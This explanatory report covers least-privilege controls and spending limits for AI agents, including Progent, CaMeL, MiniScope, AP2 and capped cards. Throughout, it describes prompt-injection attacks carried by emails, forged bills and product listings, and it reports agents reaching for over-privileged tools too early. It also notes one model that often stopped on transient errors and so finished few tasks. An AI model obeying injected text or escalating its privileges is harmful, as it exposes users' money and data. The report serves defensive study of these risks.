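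Six of the 11 models used a powerful tool too early in more than 30 per cent of tasks. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, did so in 64.9 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10 per cent.

These figures include every case where the agent switched to a powerful tool before trying all the ordinary ones, so they don't show that the models usually chose the powerful tool first. The researchers made the ordinary tools fail with temporary errors, such as a lost connection. GPT-5.2 used a powerful tool too early in 53 tasks. The powerful tool was its first choice in only 5 of them, and in 35 it came after two ordinary tools had failed. Real services often return temporary errors, so this is still a practical problem.

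General safety training doesn't seem to stop agents from using powerful tools prematurely. Yang and colleagues trained two small models to refuse harmful requests, and the training worked well for that purpose. But one model's rate of premature use fell only from 68.8 to 62.5 per cent, and the other's rose from 50.4 to 60.7 per cent. Training aimed at this problem did much better, cutting Qwen3-8B's rate to 27.0 per cent with little loss of general ability. A written instruction to prefer low privileges also helped, but less so once tools started failing.

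An agent may also not know which of its tools are powerful. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, added a label to each tool's description, such as "administer, cost 9/10", and ran the same 544 tasks on eight models. Labels helped most with Qwen3.5-397B, a large open model:

| What the model was given | Used a powerful tool too early | Used one at any point | Finished without one |
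|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 38.4% | 77.2% | 18.8% |
| Labels | 19.1% | 73.0% | 21.5% |
| An instruction to prefer low privileges | 9.9% | 53.5% | 39.5% |
| Both | 2.9% | 39.3% | 51.1% |

Labels alone mostly delayed the unnecessary use of powerful tools. The model tried each ordinary tool once, got three errors and then used a powerful tool, although any of the ordinary ones would have worked on a second attempt. Labels with irrelevant information, such as the tool's typical response time, didn't reduce early use of powerful tools on any of the eight models, so the content of the label matters.

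Claude Sonnet 4.6 hardly ever used a powerful tool too early, but without extra guidance it completed only 19.9 per cent of the tasks because it usually reported the errors and stopped.

Even with labels and an instruction, Qwen3.5-397B used a powerful tool in 39 per cent of tasks. Software that withholds those tools would reduce this to zero. Parkinson and colleagues recommend labels as a low-effort addition to enforced limits, not a replacement for them.

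### Five levels at which to narrow access

A developer can narrow an agent's access at several points, from the choice of tools to what a helper agent receives. For the electricity bill, the five levels might look like this:

| Level | What the developer decides | Electricity bill |
|---|---|---|
| Tool inventory | Which tools the agent has | A bill reader and a transfer tool, but no loan applications |
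| Invocation | Whether it may call a tool at this step | No transfer until it has read the bill |
| Arguments | Which values it may supply | At most $100, from the checking account |
| Data | Which information goes in and comes out | The amount due, but not the account's full history |
| Delegation | What a helper agent receives | The helper that reads the bill can't pay it |

Many developers work only at the first level. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) reports an audit of common frameworks for building agents. These frameworks control which tools an agent has but don't, by default, check whether each call is authorised. An agent with a transfer tool could therefore send any sum to anyone.

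Iyer and Babu combine the first two levels. Their system hides a risky tool until the task needs it and a trusted step has recorded an authorisation, such as the user's confirmation of a recipient. The protection fails if a stranger's text can create the authorisation record.

*ToolMinimize* (2026) describes software that removes personal details from an agent's tool calls when the tool doesn't need them. For example, if an agent looks up electricity tariffs and includes the user's date of birth, the software could remove the date of birth before the call leaves the computer.

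Agents increasingly delegate parts of a task to helper agents. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes a design for coding agents in which software sets an upper limit on access for the whole task before any agent has read the project's files. The main agent proposes how much access each helper should get, but that access must stay within the limit. A hidden instruction in a file is therefore read too late to raise the limit.

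Checking each agent's permissions separately can miss dangerous combinations. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) points out that an agent with no access to sensitive data may still be able to approve another agent's access to it. Parisel proposes mapping which agents can influence which others, through shared files or direct messages, and checking the map for risky combinations. The proposal is theoretical, but the concern applies to payments too. If a company lets one agent add suppliers and another pay them, an attacker who controls the first may be able to make payments through the second.

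### AgentDojo, the usual test

Researchers often test these systems on *AgentDojo* (2024), a benchmark with 97 realistic tasks and 629 security test cases. The tasks cover office work, travel booking, team chat and banking. The banking tasks use simulated accounts and transactions.

In the test described in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), the attacker's instructions sit where a stranger's text would naturally appear, such as in an email or a file. After the agent finishes, ordinary code checks what happened, for example whether money has left the account. Each defence gets one score for attacks that succeeded and another for legitimate tasks completed. Both scores are needed because an agent could block every attack by refusing to do anything.

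The benchmark's creators described its original attacks as relatively simple. A system that does well on them may do worse against an attacker who knows how it works and has time to adapt.

### Progent: rules for every tool call

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, describe a system that checks every tool call against a written policy. Each rule names a tool, allows or forbids it, and can set conditions on its arguments. A forbidding rule takes priority over an allowing one, and the software blocks any call that no rule covers. A policy for the electricity bill might contain two rules, written here in plain form:

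- allow read_file when the file is northfield-december.pdf
- allow send_money when the payee is account 4471 and the amount is at most $100

A language model drafts the first policy, so the user doesn't have to write it. The model works from the user's request and the list of available tools, before it has seen any text from outside. It can propose changes as the agent learns more.

In one of the paper's examples, a user asks the agent to carry out a to-do list that Alice has emailed. At first the policy permits only a search for that email. The list includes summarizing recent emails and posting the summary to the user's account on Slack, a workplace chat service, so the model proposes adding tools for reading email and posting to Slack. When the agent finds the user's Slack name, the model restricts posts to that name. Then the agent reads an email with a hidden instruction to forward the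 whole inbox to a stranger. This may mislead the model into proposing a rule that permits sending email.

Progent deals with this by treating new permissions differently from new restrictions. Write A(P) for the set of all tool calls that a policy P permits. A new policy P′ is a narrowing if it permits nothing that P didn't:

**A(P′) ⊆ A(P)**

Any other change is an expansion. To tell narrowings from expansions, Progent uses an SMT solver, a program that works out whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once. The solver looks for a call that P′ permits and P doesn't. If there is no such call, the new policy takes effect automatically; otherwise, it needs approval. Lowering the payment limit from $100 to $50 is a narrowing, but lowering it and adding a second payee is an expansion, because the agent could pay someone it couldn't pay before. In the Slack example, the rule for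 sending email would be an expansion, so it would need approval.

On AgentDojo, 39.9 per cent of attacks succeeded against an undefended agent built on GPT-4o. Progent cut this to 1.0 per cent, and the agent completed about as many tasks as before. With the first policy left unchanged, the rate was 2.5 per cent. With Claude Sonnet 4, which was already harder to fool, Progent cut the rate from 6.8 to 0.5 per cent.

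The 1.0 per cent rate shows mainly that the model wrote good policies. To imitate a careless user, Shi and colleagues had the software approve every expansion in the main test, so the solver could flag a dangerous change but not stop it. When a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, and removed inappropriate rules, no attacks succeeded. Ordinary users who are tired of prompts would probably do worse than that reviewer, but they would see few prompts, since only 6 per cent of policy changes were expansions.

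Progent did less well on a second benchmark, ASB, where it cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 70.3 to 3.9 per cent. Most of the attacks that still succeeded used malicious tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools. Shi and colleagues think even a person would struggle to tell the two apart without knowing which tools to trust.

Developers can add Progent without rebuilding their agent, but it needs more computing. The policy model runs once before the task starts. After each tool call, it runs again to check whether the policy might need changing and, if so, runs a second time to write the new version.

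### MiniScope: choosing among existing permissions

Many online services already divide access into named permissions, called scopes. They use OAuth, a standard that lets one application access a user's account on another without the user's password. Some scopes include others. For example, permission to manage a calendar usually includes permission to read it.

MiniScope, which Zhu and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses this structure to choose an agent's permissions. According to *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026), it ranks permissions by which scopes contain which, and then uses an integer program to make the final selection. An integer program is a method for finding the cheapest combination of yes-or-no choices that meets a set of requirements. A simple version would be:

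**minimise the total cost of the chosen scopes, so that every call the task needs is covered by at least one of them**

Suppose a task requires reading a calendar and a contact list. The service offers a narrow scope for each, with a weight of 1, and a scope for the whole account, with a weight of 10. The two narrow scopes have a total weight of 2, so the program picks them over the broad one. Someone has to set the weights, which should reflect how much harm each scope could do.

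There may be no single smallest set of permissions for a task. One scope might let an agent read every message in one folder, while another lets it read only the subject lines in all folders. If either is enough for the task, neither is plainly the lesser privilege, because each reveals something the other doesn't. The choice then depends on the cost of each scope. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* notes that MiniScope's creators don't discuss whether the best answer is unique.

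The service's scopes also limit this approach. If a bank offers only two scopes, one for viewing accounts and one for making payments, granting just the viewing scope can keep a budgeting agent from paying anyone, but neither scope can restrict a bill-paying agent to one payee.

### Policies written from trusted information

In *Contextual Agent Security*, Tsai and Bagdasarian (2025) also have a language model write a policy for each task, but this model never reads anything an attacker could have written. The developer decides what the model may see, such as the user's name, the date and file names. The agent itself can still read emails and documents, so an attacker could fool the agent but can't change the policy that restrains it.

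In one example, Alice asks the agent to reply to urgent work emails. The policy lets the agent send email only from Alice, only to addresses at her company and only with the word "urgent" in the subject line. It forbids deleting anything. Each rule has a short reason in plain English, so the user or an expert can review it. If the software blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and can try something else.

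The researchers tested a prototype on 20 office tasks, such as backing up important files by email, and ran each task five times. With no restrictions, the agent completed an average of 14.0 tasks. With the contextual policies, it completed 12.0, about the same as the 12.2 it completed under a fixed rule that forbade only deletion. Under a fixed rule against changing anything, it completed none.

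In the much smaller security test, the researchers planted one email from an employee asking for all messages about urgent security problems to be forwarded. The unrestricted agent forwarded them even when the user had only asked it to sort emails. The contextual policies blocked this in every task except one, where the user had asked the agent to carry out the instructions in urgent emails. This is encouraging, but a test with one planted email is weak evidence of how the system would cope with a determined attacker. Writing a policy can add several seconds to each task, although a developer could reuse policies for common requests.

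### CaMeL: tracking where information came from

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, splits the agent's work between two models. *CaMeLoT* (2026), a proposal to extend the system, describes how it works. The planning model sees the user's request but no outside text, and writes the plan as a short computer program. A second model reads emails, web pages and bills, and extracts the values the plan needs. It can't call tools or send instructions to the planner. Separate software, called the interpreter, runs the program and makes the tool calls.

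For the electricity bill, the plan might have three steps: open the bill, extract the amount and the account number, and send the payment. A hidden instruction in the bill to buy gift cards would have no effect, because the plan has no step for buying anything and the model that reads the bill can't add one.

The attacker can still tamper with the values that the second model extracts, so CaMeL labels every value with its source and with who may read it. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks these labels against the developer's policy. A policy could require the payee's account number to come from the user or from the bank's list of saved payees. A number from an emailed bill would then fail the check, even though the plan included sending a payment. The label for readers could stop the agent from emailing the user's bank balance to somebody who isn't allowed to see it.

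*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) compares CaMeL with a sandbox. If the sandbox permits email, a hidden instruction can still make the agent email private data. CaMeL can let the agent send the email but stop it from including the private data.

One disadvantage is that developers have to build the agent around CaMeL's plan and interpreter. Shi and colleagues also consider CaMeL less useful than an ordinary agent. Its plans use a restricted form of Python, a common programming language, and *Operationalizing CaMeL* argues that some of Python's features make it hard to prove in advance where information will flow.

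### Predicting permissions from the request

Companies usually assign permissions by role. Everyone in finance, for example, might have access to the invoice system, whatever they are working on that day. Changing a person's permissions for every task would take too much administrative work, but an agent receives its task as text, which software can read immediately.

Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, tested a system that tries to limit an agent's permissions to those its task needs. The system starts with the permissions of the user's department. A small language model then reads the request and predicts which of 15 permissions the task needs. The data set had 600 requests at an invented company, with 100 held back for testing.

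To measure the reduction in risk, Noyan gave the most dangerous permissions a weight of 3 and the others a weight of 2 or 1, for a total of 31. Limiting permissions by department removed 27.9 per cent of this weight on average. Adding the predictions for each task raised this to 84.4 per cent.

The second figure overstates the system's performance because it also counts permissions removed by mistake. A system that granted nothing would score 100 per cent. In the test, 23 per cent of tasks lacked at least one permission they needed. Noyan had decided beforehand that the system would be ready for real use only if the prediction model denied a needed permission in fewer than 10 per cent of tasks and met a standard for granting permissions accurately. No version met both conditions. Claude Haiku 4.5, a larger general-purpose model, came close to meeting the first, at 11 per cent, but granted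 more permissions that tasks didn't need.

Noyan didn't test any attacks, and warns that the model would grant too much access if an attacker altered the task description. Training took only about 14 minutes on a single graphics processor, and a company can run the model on its own computers.

The permission to read the company database accounted for about a third of the remaining excess risk. It covered both harmless and confidential records, so no prediction could separate them. Noyan therefore thinks dividing permissions more finely would now help more than improving the model.

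### Elastic least privilege

An agent may need a powerful permission for only a few minutes of a long task. In October 2026, Parkinson and colleagues proposed lending such permissions to agents and limiting their use with a budget. The agent always has a small set of basic permissions and can borrow others from a larger set that its owner has approved. Borrowed permissions expire, and each one uses up part of the budget while the agent holds it. The budget refills slowly, and if it runs out, the agent loses every permission it has borrowed.

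The price depends on how powerful the permissions are and how close the agent is to a forbidden combination:

**cost per minute = 1 ÷ (1 − φ) × total power of the borrowed permissions**

In the paper's example, reading has a power of 1, writing 3 and changing settings 9. The forbidden combination is text from strangers, private data and a way to affect the outside world. φ is the share of these three that the agent has already had in the current session. If it has had one, φ is 1/3 and the multiplier is 1.5. If it has had two, φ is 2/3 and the multiplier is 3, and the software refuses access to the remaining one, whatever the budget. Repeated requests also increase the amount each request takes from the budget.

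For a programming agent that has been reading strangers' comments, read access to a public project uses 1.5 units a minute (1.5 × 1). Read and write access uses 12 units a minute (3 × 4), because writing publicly can affect the outside world. An agent that reads the code for 14 minutes, then borrows write access for six minutes to make a correction, uses 93 units. Borrowing both for all 20 minutes would have used 240.

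The same example includes an attack in which a hidden instruction makes the agent try to collect and publish the user's private code. The agent gets read access to eight private projects before a limit blocks access to a ninth. The rule on forbidden combinations stops it from publishing any of the code.

These numbers come from a short simulation with settings chosen for illustration. Parkinson and colleagues haven't tested the full system on real agents, and they say it is an open question whether agents would respond sensibly to prices. The study of labelled tools suggests that showing a price would help somewhat, but an agent may still borrow a powerful permission when something goes wrong. The budget and the forbidden combinations are probably the more valuable part of the system because they don't depend on the agent's choices.

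### Paying the electricity bill again

Suppose a user writes: "Pay my electricity bill. It should be under $100." A policy based on this request can limit the agent to one transfer of under $100. It can't specify the payee's account number, because the user didn't give it. The number is on the bill, which a criminal may have forged.

The limit still helps, because a forged bill can then cost the user at most $100. But limiting the agent to one transfer is difficult. Tsai and Bagdasarian's prototype checks each action without considering earlier ones, so it would approve ten separate payments of $100. Progent's rules also describe one call at a time. Its policy model could withdraw the permission to pay after the first payment, and the solver would accept the change because it narrows the agent's permissions, but the model might not propose it. Having the payment software count the transfers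 would be more reliable.

Checking the payee is fairly easy if the user has paid the company before. In the Northfield Electric example, the saved account ends in 4471 and the forged bill gives one ending in 9032. If the developer treats the list of saved accounts as trusted, Tsai and Bagdasarian's system can write the correct account into the policy. CaMeL can require the account number to come from the list. In Progent, the user or developer can put the saved account in a standing rule. All three would then block the payment to the account on the forged bill.

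A new payee is much harder, and Progent's safeguard can even work against the user. Suppose its first policy allows a transfer of up to $100 to anyone. After the agent reads the forged bill, the policy model proposes allowing payments only to account 9032, which belongs to the criminal. Because this permits fewer calls than before, the solver classes it as a narrowing, and it takes effect without approval. If the first policy had allowed no transfers until the payee was known, adding 9032 would have been an expansion, and Progent could have required the user's approval. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that Progent can't stop attacks that stay within the permissions a task needs.

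CaMeL would label the number as coming from the bill, and a suitable policy would block the payment. But that policy would also block payment of a genuine first bill, because the label shows where the number came from, not whether it is correct.

The table shows what each design would do. These outcomes follow from how the systems work, and nobody has tested them on this case.

| System | Forged bill from a company the user has paid before | First bill from a new company |
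|---|---|---|
| Iyer and Babu's hidden tools | Doesn't check the account number once the transfer tool is available | The same |
| MiniScope | Doesn't check it, if one scope covers payments to anyone | The same |
| Contextual policies | Blocks the payment, if the saved payees count as trusted | Has to forbid the payment or allow any payee |
| Progent | Blocks the payment, if a standing rule names the saved account | Asks the user, but only if the first policy allowed no transfers |
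| CaMeL | Blocks the payment, if the policy requires a saved payee | Refuses, whether the bill is genuine or forged |
| Noyan's predicted permissions | Doesn't check the account number | The same |
| Elastic least privilege | Refuses without the owner's approval, if the agent has also seen private data | The same |

So somebody has to confirm a new payee's account number. The user shouldn't rely on the bill or a phone number printed on it, because a forger would have changed both. A number from an old paper bill or the company's official website would be a better check. Once the user has confirmed the account and saved it with the bank, software can handle later bills.

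### Objections and replies

**Many requests are ambiguous.** If a user asks an agent to "deal with my bills", it isn't clear whether the agent may pay them, dispute them or just put them in a folder. Shi and colleagues accept that an ambiguous request can produce a policy that is too broad. They report that, in their tests, Progent still stopped many attacks designed to exploit users' mistakes. Tsai and Bagdasarian suggest showing the user the policy and the reasons for it before the agent starts. This makes sense for payments, but people would soon stop reading the policies if the agent showed one for every small task.

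**Some tasks don't reveal which permissions they need until they're underway.** Nobody can write a complete policy for "do what my manager's email asks" without reading the email. Tsai and Bagdasarian call this a fundamental limit of their approach, since their policy model isn't allowed to read the email. Progent handles the problem better because it can add permissions during the task, with approval. Elastic least privilege lets the agent borrow permissions from a budget the owner approved in advance, and asks the owner when a request exceeds that budget. In both systems, a user who approves requests carelessly can give an attacker access.

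The combination that elastic least privilege forbids can also block legitimate tasks. Moving code from a private project to a public one may involve reading strangers' comments, reading private data and writing in public, so the agent needs a special exception. Parkinson and colleagues suggest that a trusted process could instead clean the material and pass it to a separate session.

**The language model that writes the policy may get it wrong.** *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticises Progent on this point, warning that hostile text could cause the policy model to loosen the rules and that handwritten policies are also prone to errors. Progent's solver addresses the risk from hostile text well if someone reviews the expansions. Tsai and Bagdasarian avoid that risk by keeping hostile text away from the policy model.

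Neither method catches a rule that was wrong from the start. For example, the sample policy for Alice's urgent emails is supposed to permit only recipients at work.com, but as printed it just checks that "@work.com" appears somewhere in the address. It would also accept bob@work.com.attacker.example, which belongs to a different domain. Tsai and Bagdasarian recognise that such patterns are awkward and suggest a simpler language for writing rules. A developer could also have experts write the few rules that matter most, such as those for payments, and let the model write the rest.

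**The systems restrict an agent's actions but don't control what it tells its user.** Progent would not stop a hostile page from making the agent tell the user that Northfield has changed banks. The user might then approve the new account or send the money themselves. Shi and colleagues leave this to other defences, such as better-trained models.

**These methods are a poor fit for agents that control the screen.** Shi and colleagues say their method, which relies on named tools and arguments, doesn't yet apply to such agents. They suggest restricting clicks to the part of the screen that a permitted application occupies. This would keep the agent out of other applications, much as Anthropic's per-application permissions do. But it wouldn't distinguish a bank's "Pay" button from its "Cancel" button.

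*Secure and Efficient Access Control for Computer-Use Agents via Context Space* (2025) describes CSAgent, an access control system for agents that use a computer. CSAgent can generate its policies automatically, but for programs with a graphical interface this involves analysing the source code, which the paper describes as an obstacle to wider use. According to the paper, access control is also likely to be less effective on websites because they vary so much. A bank is unlikely to share its source code with outsiders for this purpose. It could more easily offer a connector with a payment tool that takes a payee and an amount, and most of the methods described here could then apply.

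## How can an agent be allowed to spend, but only a little?

A user can let an agent spend by giving it a small, separate source of money instead of access to the main bank account. This lowers the expected loss by reducing the amount within reach. For example, a $20 card limit would have blocked the $31.43 egg order that OpenAI's Operator placed for Geoffrey Fowler.

A capped card is one of several levels of authority between looking at an account and controlling it:

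| What the agent gets | What it can do alone | Most it can lose before the user notices |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only access | See balances and transactions | No money, but possibly private information |
| Permission to prepare payments | Fill in a payment for the user to send | Nothing, unless the user approves a bad payment |
| A capped single-use card | Make one purchase | The cap |
| A standing budget | Buy repeatedly | The cap for each period, times the number of periods |
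| Full account access | Anything the user can do | The whole balance and any available credit |

### Looking without paying

OpenAI's *A new personal finance experience in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a read-only link to users' financial accounts. OpenAI opened it to Pro subscribers in the United States in May and to Plus subscribers in June. Users can connect accounts from more than 12,000 institutions through Plaid, a company that passes financial data from banks to apps. ChatGPT can see balances, transactions, investments and debts, but not full account numbers. According to the Miami Herald, an OpenAI product lead told Bloomberg that ChatGPT can't use the link to move money, trade or pay bills.

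The Plaid link lets ChatGPT read a user's bank statement but not reach the transfer form, so a prompt injection can't use the link to send money. Permission to open the bank's website would give ChatGPT access to both.

*‘You don’t want rogue agents’* (Hong, 2026) reports that Meta's personal agent, Muse, has had a similar link through Plaid since its launch in September 2026. Muse can also send emails, so a prompt injection might try to make it email the user's balances to a stranger. Read-only access to the bank wouldn't prevent that.

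Financial information can also remain after a user disconnects an account. OpenAI deletes the synced account data within 30 days, but financial details in old conversations stay until the user deletes those conversations.

### Preparing a payment or a trade

In August 2026, the German bank Scalable Capital let customers connect ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, which could analyse portfolios, set up savings plans and place trades. Hong reports that users had to approve the trades, and that the assistants couldn't make payments or withdraw money.

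The ban on withdrawals is probably the more dependable of these two protections. People often approve bad requests, as Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands showed, but a thief who fools both the assistant and the customer still can't withdraw money. The customer could lose money on a bad trade, though.

Meow, a banking platform for businesses, divides an agent's authority into four permissions. According to *AI Agent Banking Security* (Arvanaghi, 2026), every agent can read balances and transactions, and the customer decides whether it can also make transfers, use cards or handle bills. A bookkeeping agent needs only read access. Each agent has its own credential, so the customer can revoke one agent's access without affecting the others.

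Meow has no built-in spending cap, but the customer can write a policy, such as requiring a controller's approval for any wire above $10,000. The platform then holds larger wires until the controller approves them. Without a policy, whoever started a transfer can complete it in Meow's dashboard without a second person checking it.

### A limited purchase, step by step

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is a set of rules for recording what a user has allowed an agent to buy. Google announced it in September 2025. Version 0.2, released in April 2026, added support for purchases made while the user is away.

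Suppose a user wants a particular pair of shoes from a shop called Hillside if the price falls to $60 or less by Friday. Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the purchase would work roughly like this:

1. The agent turns the request into limits: Hillside is the only payee, the most it can pay is $60, and the permission expires on Friday.
2. A trusted screen, run by ordinary software with no language model, shows the limits to the user. The user approves them, for instance with a fingerprint, and the software produces signed records called mandates. One covers the purchase and the other the payment.
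3. The price drops to $55. Hillside signs a description of the order, and the agent signs a second pair of mandates for this order and this amount.
4. The credential provider, which is the company that supplies the user's payment details, checks the signatures and compares the payment with the user's limits. If everything matches, it releases a payment credential for this order. The card network may make the same checks.
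5. Hillside checks that the order is the one it signed and that it meets the user's conditions. Its payment processor checks that the credential belongs to this order.
6. The agent receives signed receipts. If a check fails, it receives an error instead and the purchase stops.

The mandates from step 2 contain a key that identifies the agent, so a thief who copied them couldn't use them without the agent's matching private key. Hillside can also ask the user to confirm if it isn't sure what the user wanted, according to AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*.

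AP2 requires ordinary software, rather than a language model, to enforce these limits, even at a company that uses a language model for other work. AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* treats prompt injection as impossible to prevent and every agent as a potential attacker, so the protocol relies on the limits to contain the damage.

AP2's *Payment Mandate* lets a user restrict the payees, the cards, the date and the amount of each payment, or set a total budget for repeated payments. In its worked example, the mandate names one shop, allows up to $200 and expires after an hour.

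The documentation defines the limit on each payment in cents, but one of its examples is 100.50, which makes sense only in dollars. If one company wrote a $200 limit as 20,000 cents and another company's software read the number as dollars, the limit would become $20,000.

Limits on repeated payments are also harder to enforce, because somebody has to keep a running total. As of June 2026, FARIGATE, a vendor of software that checks agents' payments, recorded AP2's budget and recurrence limits but didn't yet enforce them. A user could have signed a $1,000 budget, and the software wouldn't have stopped the agent from exceeding it.

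Even when a spending limit is meant for one purchase, something has to check that the agent doesn't reuse it. AP2 forbids the shopping agent to approve a second order under the same limits unless it has a receipt rejecting the first. But AP2 relies on the agent's "non-deterministic portion", meaning the language model, to follow this rule, and a prompt injection could mislead the model. Credential providers, networks and payment processors may reject overlapping orders, but AP2 doesn't require them to. If the model broke the rule and none of these companies rejected the extra orders, the agent could make several purchases, each up to the $60 limit.

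### A token for one shop

OpenAI and Stripe's Agentic Commerce Protocol uses a payment token with narrower limits. OpenAI sends the user's card details and an allowance to the payment processor that the shop already uses. The processor stores the card and returns a token, which OpenAI passes to the shop. The example allowance in the protocol's *Delegate payment* permits one payment of up to $100 to one shop, in one checkout session, before an expiry date.

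According to Eco's *ACP Agentic Commerce Protocol explained*, a vendor's guide, the payment processor enforces the limits and the agent never gets the card number. If the shop tried to charge $140 on the $100 token, the processor would refuse. Under OpenAI's *Delegated Payment Spec*, the shop and its processor still handle refunds and disputed charges, as they would for any other sale.

Some processors have offered fewer features for agent payments than for ordinary card payments. Worldpay's *ACP delegate token* says its version supports only guest payments and doesn't offer 3DS, which lets the cardholder's bank ask the customer to confirm an online payment. The token would still limit the amount, but the bank couldn't use 3DS to ask about a suspicious order.

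The token limits what the shop can charge, but the example has no field for what the user asked the agent to buy. *Agentic checkout*, a small open-source wallet, also checks the order. It gets the order directly from the shop rather than relying on the agent's description, then checks the shop, the types of item, the price of each item and the total against the user's rules. If the order passes, the wallet creates a token for that shop and that exact total. If an agent described a $90 gift card as a pair of shoes, the wallet would still check it as a gift card, provided that the shop had labelled it correctly.

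### What each system proves

Mastercard's Verifiable Intent produces a record of what the user authorised. Mastercard developed it with Google, according to Kaushik, the chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that sets sign-in standards. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, introduced in October 2025, has agents sign their requests to shops, so shops can tell recognised agents from unknown bots.

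| System | What it shows | Who can refuse the payment |
|---|---|---|
| AP2 | The user approved certain limits, and a particular agent chose this order | The credential provider, card network, shop and payment processor |
| Agentic Commerce Protocol | This shop may charge up to this amount for this checkout | The shop's payment processor |
| Mastercard's Verifiable Intent | What the user authorised, as evidence in a dispute | Nobody, on the strength of the record alone |
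| Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol | Which agent is contacting the shop | The shop |
| A capped virtual card | Nothing about the user's wishes | The card issuer |

A shop could use these systems together, for example by recognising an agent through Visa's protocol and then checking an AP2 mandate. The FIDO Alliance (2026) announced in April that it would develop common standards, starting from AP2 and Verifiable Intent. It also took over AP2 from Google to keep the protocol open to other companies.

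### Cards and profiles for agents

A virtual card is a card number without a physical card, and the issuer can give each number its own limits. Unlike AP2, it works at shops that don't support agent protocols, because the shop receives an ordinary card payment.

In October 2026 the payments processor FIS argued for virtual cards made for agents, with a spending limit, a list of permitted shops and automatic expiry. Cross (2026), in *AI Agents Payment Authority Pushed by Walmart and Banks*, describes these controls as deliberate friction, after years of the industry trying to make paying easier. The same article reports that in November Walmart planned to launch Agent Profiles, which would let customers set a spending limit for an agent or require approval before it completes a purchase.

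Walmart can stop an agent from spending too much at Walmart, but the customer's profile there has no effect at other shops. A virtual card's limit applies wherever the issuer allows the card, though the issuer normally sees the shop and the total, not the items in the basket.

PYMNTS's *AI Agents Need Permissioned Funding Sources. Not Company Bank Accounts* (2026) argues that a business's agent needs permission to spend but may not need money of its own. A company could keep its cash in one place and authorize each agent to make approved purchases, instead of leaving small balances in dozens of accounts. But a prepaid balance limits the loss even if the software checking the permissions fails.

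A single-use card can be annoying when the final price is uncertain. If Hillside charges $55 for the shoes and $7 for delivery, a card capped at $60 will be declined and the agent will have to go back to the user. The protection is worth that inconvenience, which the user can avoid by setting the cap at $65. Single-use cards are less suitable for subscriptions, because the seller needs to charge the card again each month.

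### How much can a capped agent lose?

The maximum loss depends on the cap and on how long a problem goes unnoticed:

**maximum loss = cap per period × number of periods before someone stops it**

An agent with a single-use $60 card for one shop can lose at most $60. With a budget of $50 a day, it can lose $1,500 if nobody notices a problem for 30 days. Checking once a week would reduce this to $350. An alert after every purchase would probably reduce the loss further, if the user reads the alerts.

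A second cap limits losses even if nobody is watching the agent's spending. If the $50 daily budget also has a monthly cap of $200, the user can lose at most $200 in a month. The agent can still spend $50 on a busy day, so the user gives up little flexibility.

The opposite mistake is to set a total without limiting each payment. If a mandate allows 12 monthly payments and a total of $1,000, the figures in AP2's examples, the agent could spend the whole $1,000 in the first month. Adding a $90 limit on each payment would cap the first month's loss at $90.

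A cap also fails if the agent can create more cards. An agent that issues itself 25 cards with $60 on each has $1,500 to spend. The user, or software that the agent can't control, should issue the cards and count their combined value.

### Spending limits in crypto wallets

Spending caps are especially useful for cryptocurrency because the payments are hard to undo. On Dakota, a crypto payment platform, a customer can give an agent a mandate that limits whom it can pay and how much it can spend. According to Dakota's *Direct control*, the mandate permits nothing until the customer signs it.

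Dakota's documentation also describes how a budget can grow by accident. If each payee has a separate limit of $50 a day, an agent with three payees can spend $150 a day. Adding a fourth payee raises the total to $200, although nobody changed a limit. Dakota therefore lets a customer add a payee only if the mandate also caps total spending across all payees. Replacing one payee with another counts as adding one, because the new payee starts with an unused budget.

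Scheduled payments cause a similar problem because they don't reduce the balance until they go out. Dakota counts them against the budget for the period when they are due. If an agent has a $200 monthly ceiling and has scheduled $150 of payments for December, it has $50 left for that month.

Agents can also pay for online services in cryptocurrency through x402, a protocol named after the web's 402 "Payment Required" status code. The service requests payment, the agent's wallet sends proof that it has authorised the payment, and a company called a facilitator usually checks the proof and completes the transaction. The amounts are often small, which suits an agent that buys data or computing a little at a time.

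Researchers have found serious weaknesses in x402. *When HTTP 402 Meets the Blockchain* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 major facilitators, used by more than 60,000 sellers and 360,000 buyers, and identified four kinds of attack, including getting services without paying, stealing assets and stopping a service from working. *Five Attacks on x402 Agentic Payment Protocol* (Li, Wang and Wang, 2026) demonstrated attacks that left a seller unpaid or a buyer charged but refused the service.

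A spending cap limits how much a buyer can lose this way but doesn't ensure that the seller delivers the service. An agent that pays 10 cents, receives nothing and tries again could make 500 such payments within a $50 budget. The wallet's software could prevent most of this loss by stopping payments to a seller after a few failed purchases.

### What gets through within the limit

A cap limits how much an agent spends, but it doesn't prevent bad purchases. An agent can stay under a $60 cap and still buy the wrong size of shoe, or pay a dishonest shop that never sends anything. AP2's signatures don't prevent this either, because the agent chooses the product before it signs for the order. A seller who influences that choice can still get a valid signature.

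Debi and colleagues demonstrated this on an earlier version of AP2 in *Whispers of Wealth* (2026). Instructions hidden in product descriptions changed how the agent ranked the products, and a malicious user could make the agent reveal another user's data. They ran only ten trials of a single shopping task.

Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026), in *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, ran a much larger study on version 0.2. They collected attacks in which false statements in a shop's listing had led an agent to place the wrong order, then checked which of those orders AP2's limits would have rejected. The agents used 27 models.

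| What the seller achieved | Successful attacks | Effect of AP2's limits |
|---|---|---|
| Redirected the payment to another account | 634 | The list of permitted payees stopped all of them |
| Charged more than the displayed price | 534 | A limit at the expected price stopped all of them |
| Sold a dearer product | 567 | A tight limit stopped all of them, but a generous one did not |
| Added an item without changing the total | 597 | The amount limit stopped none of them |

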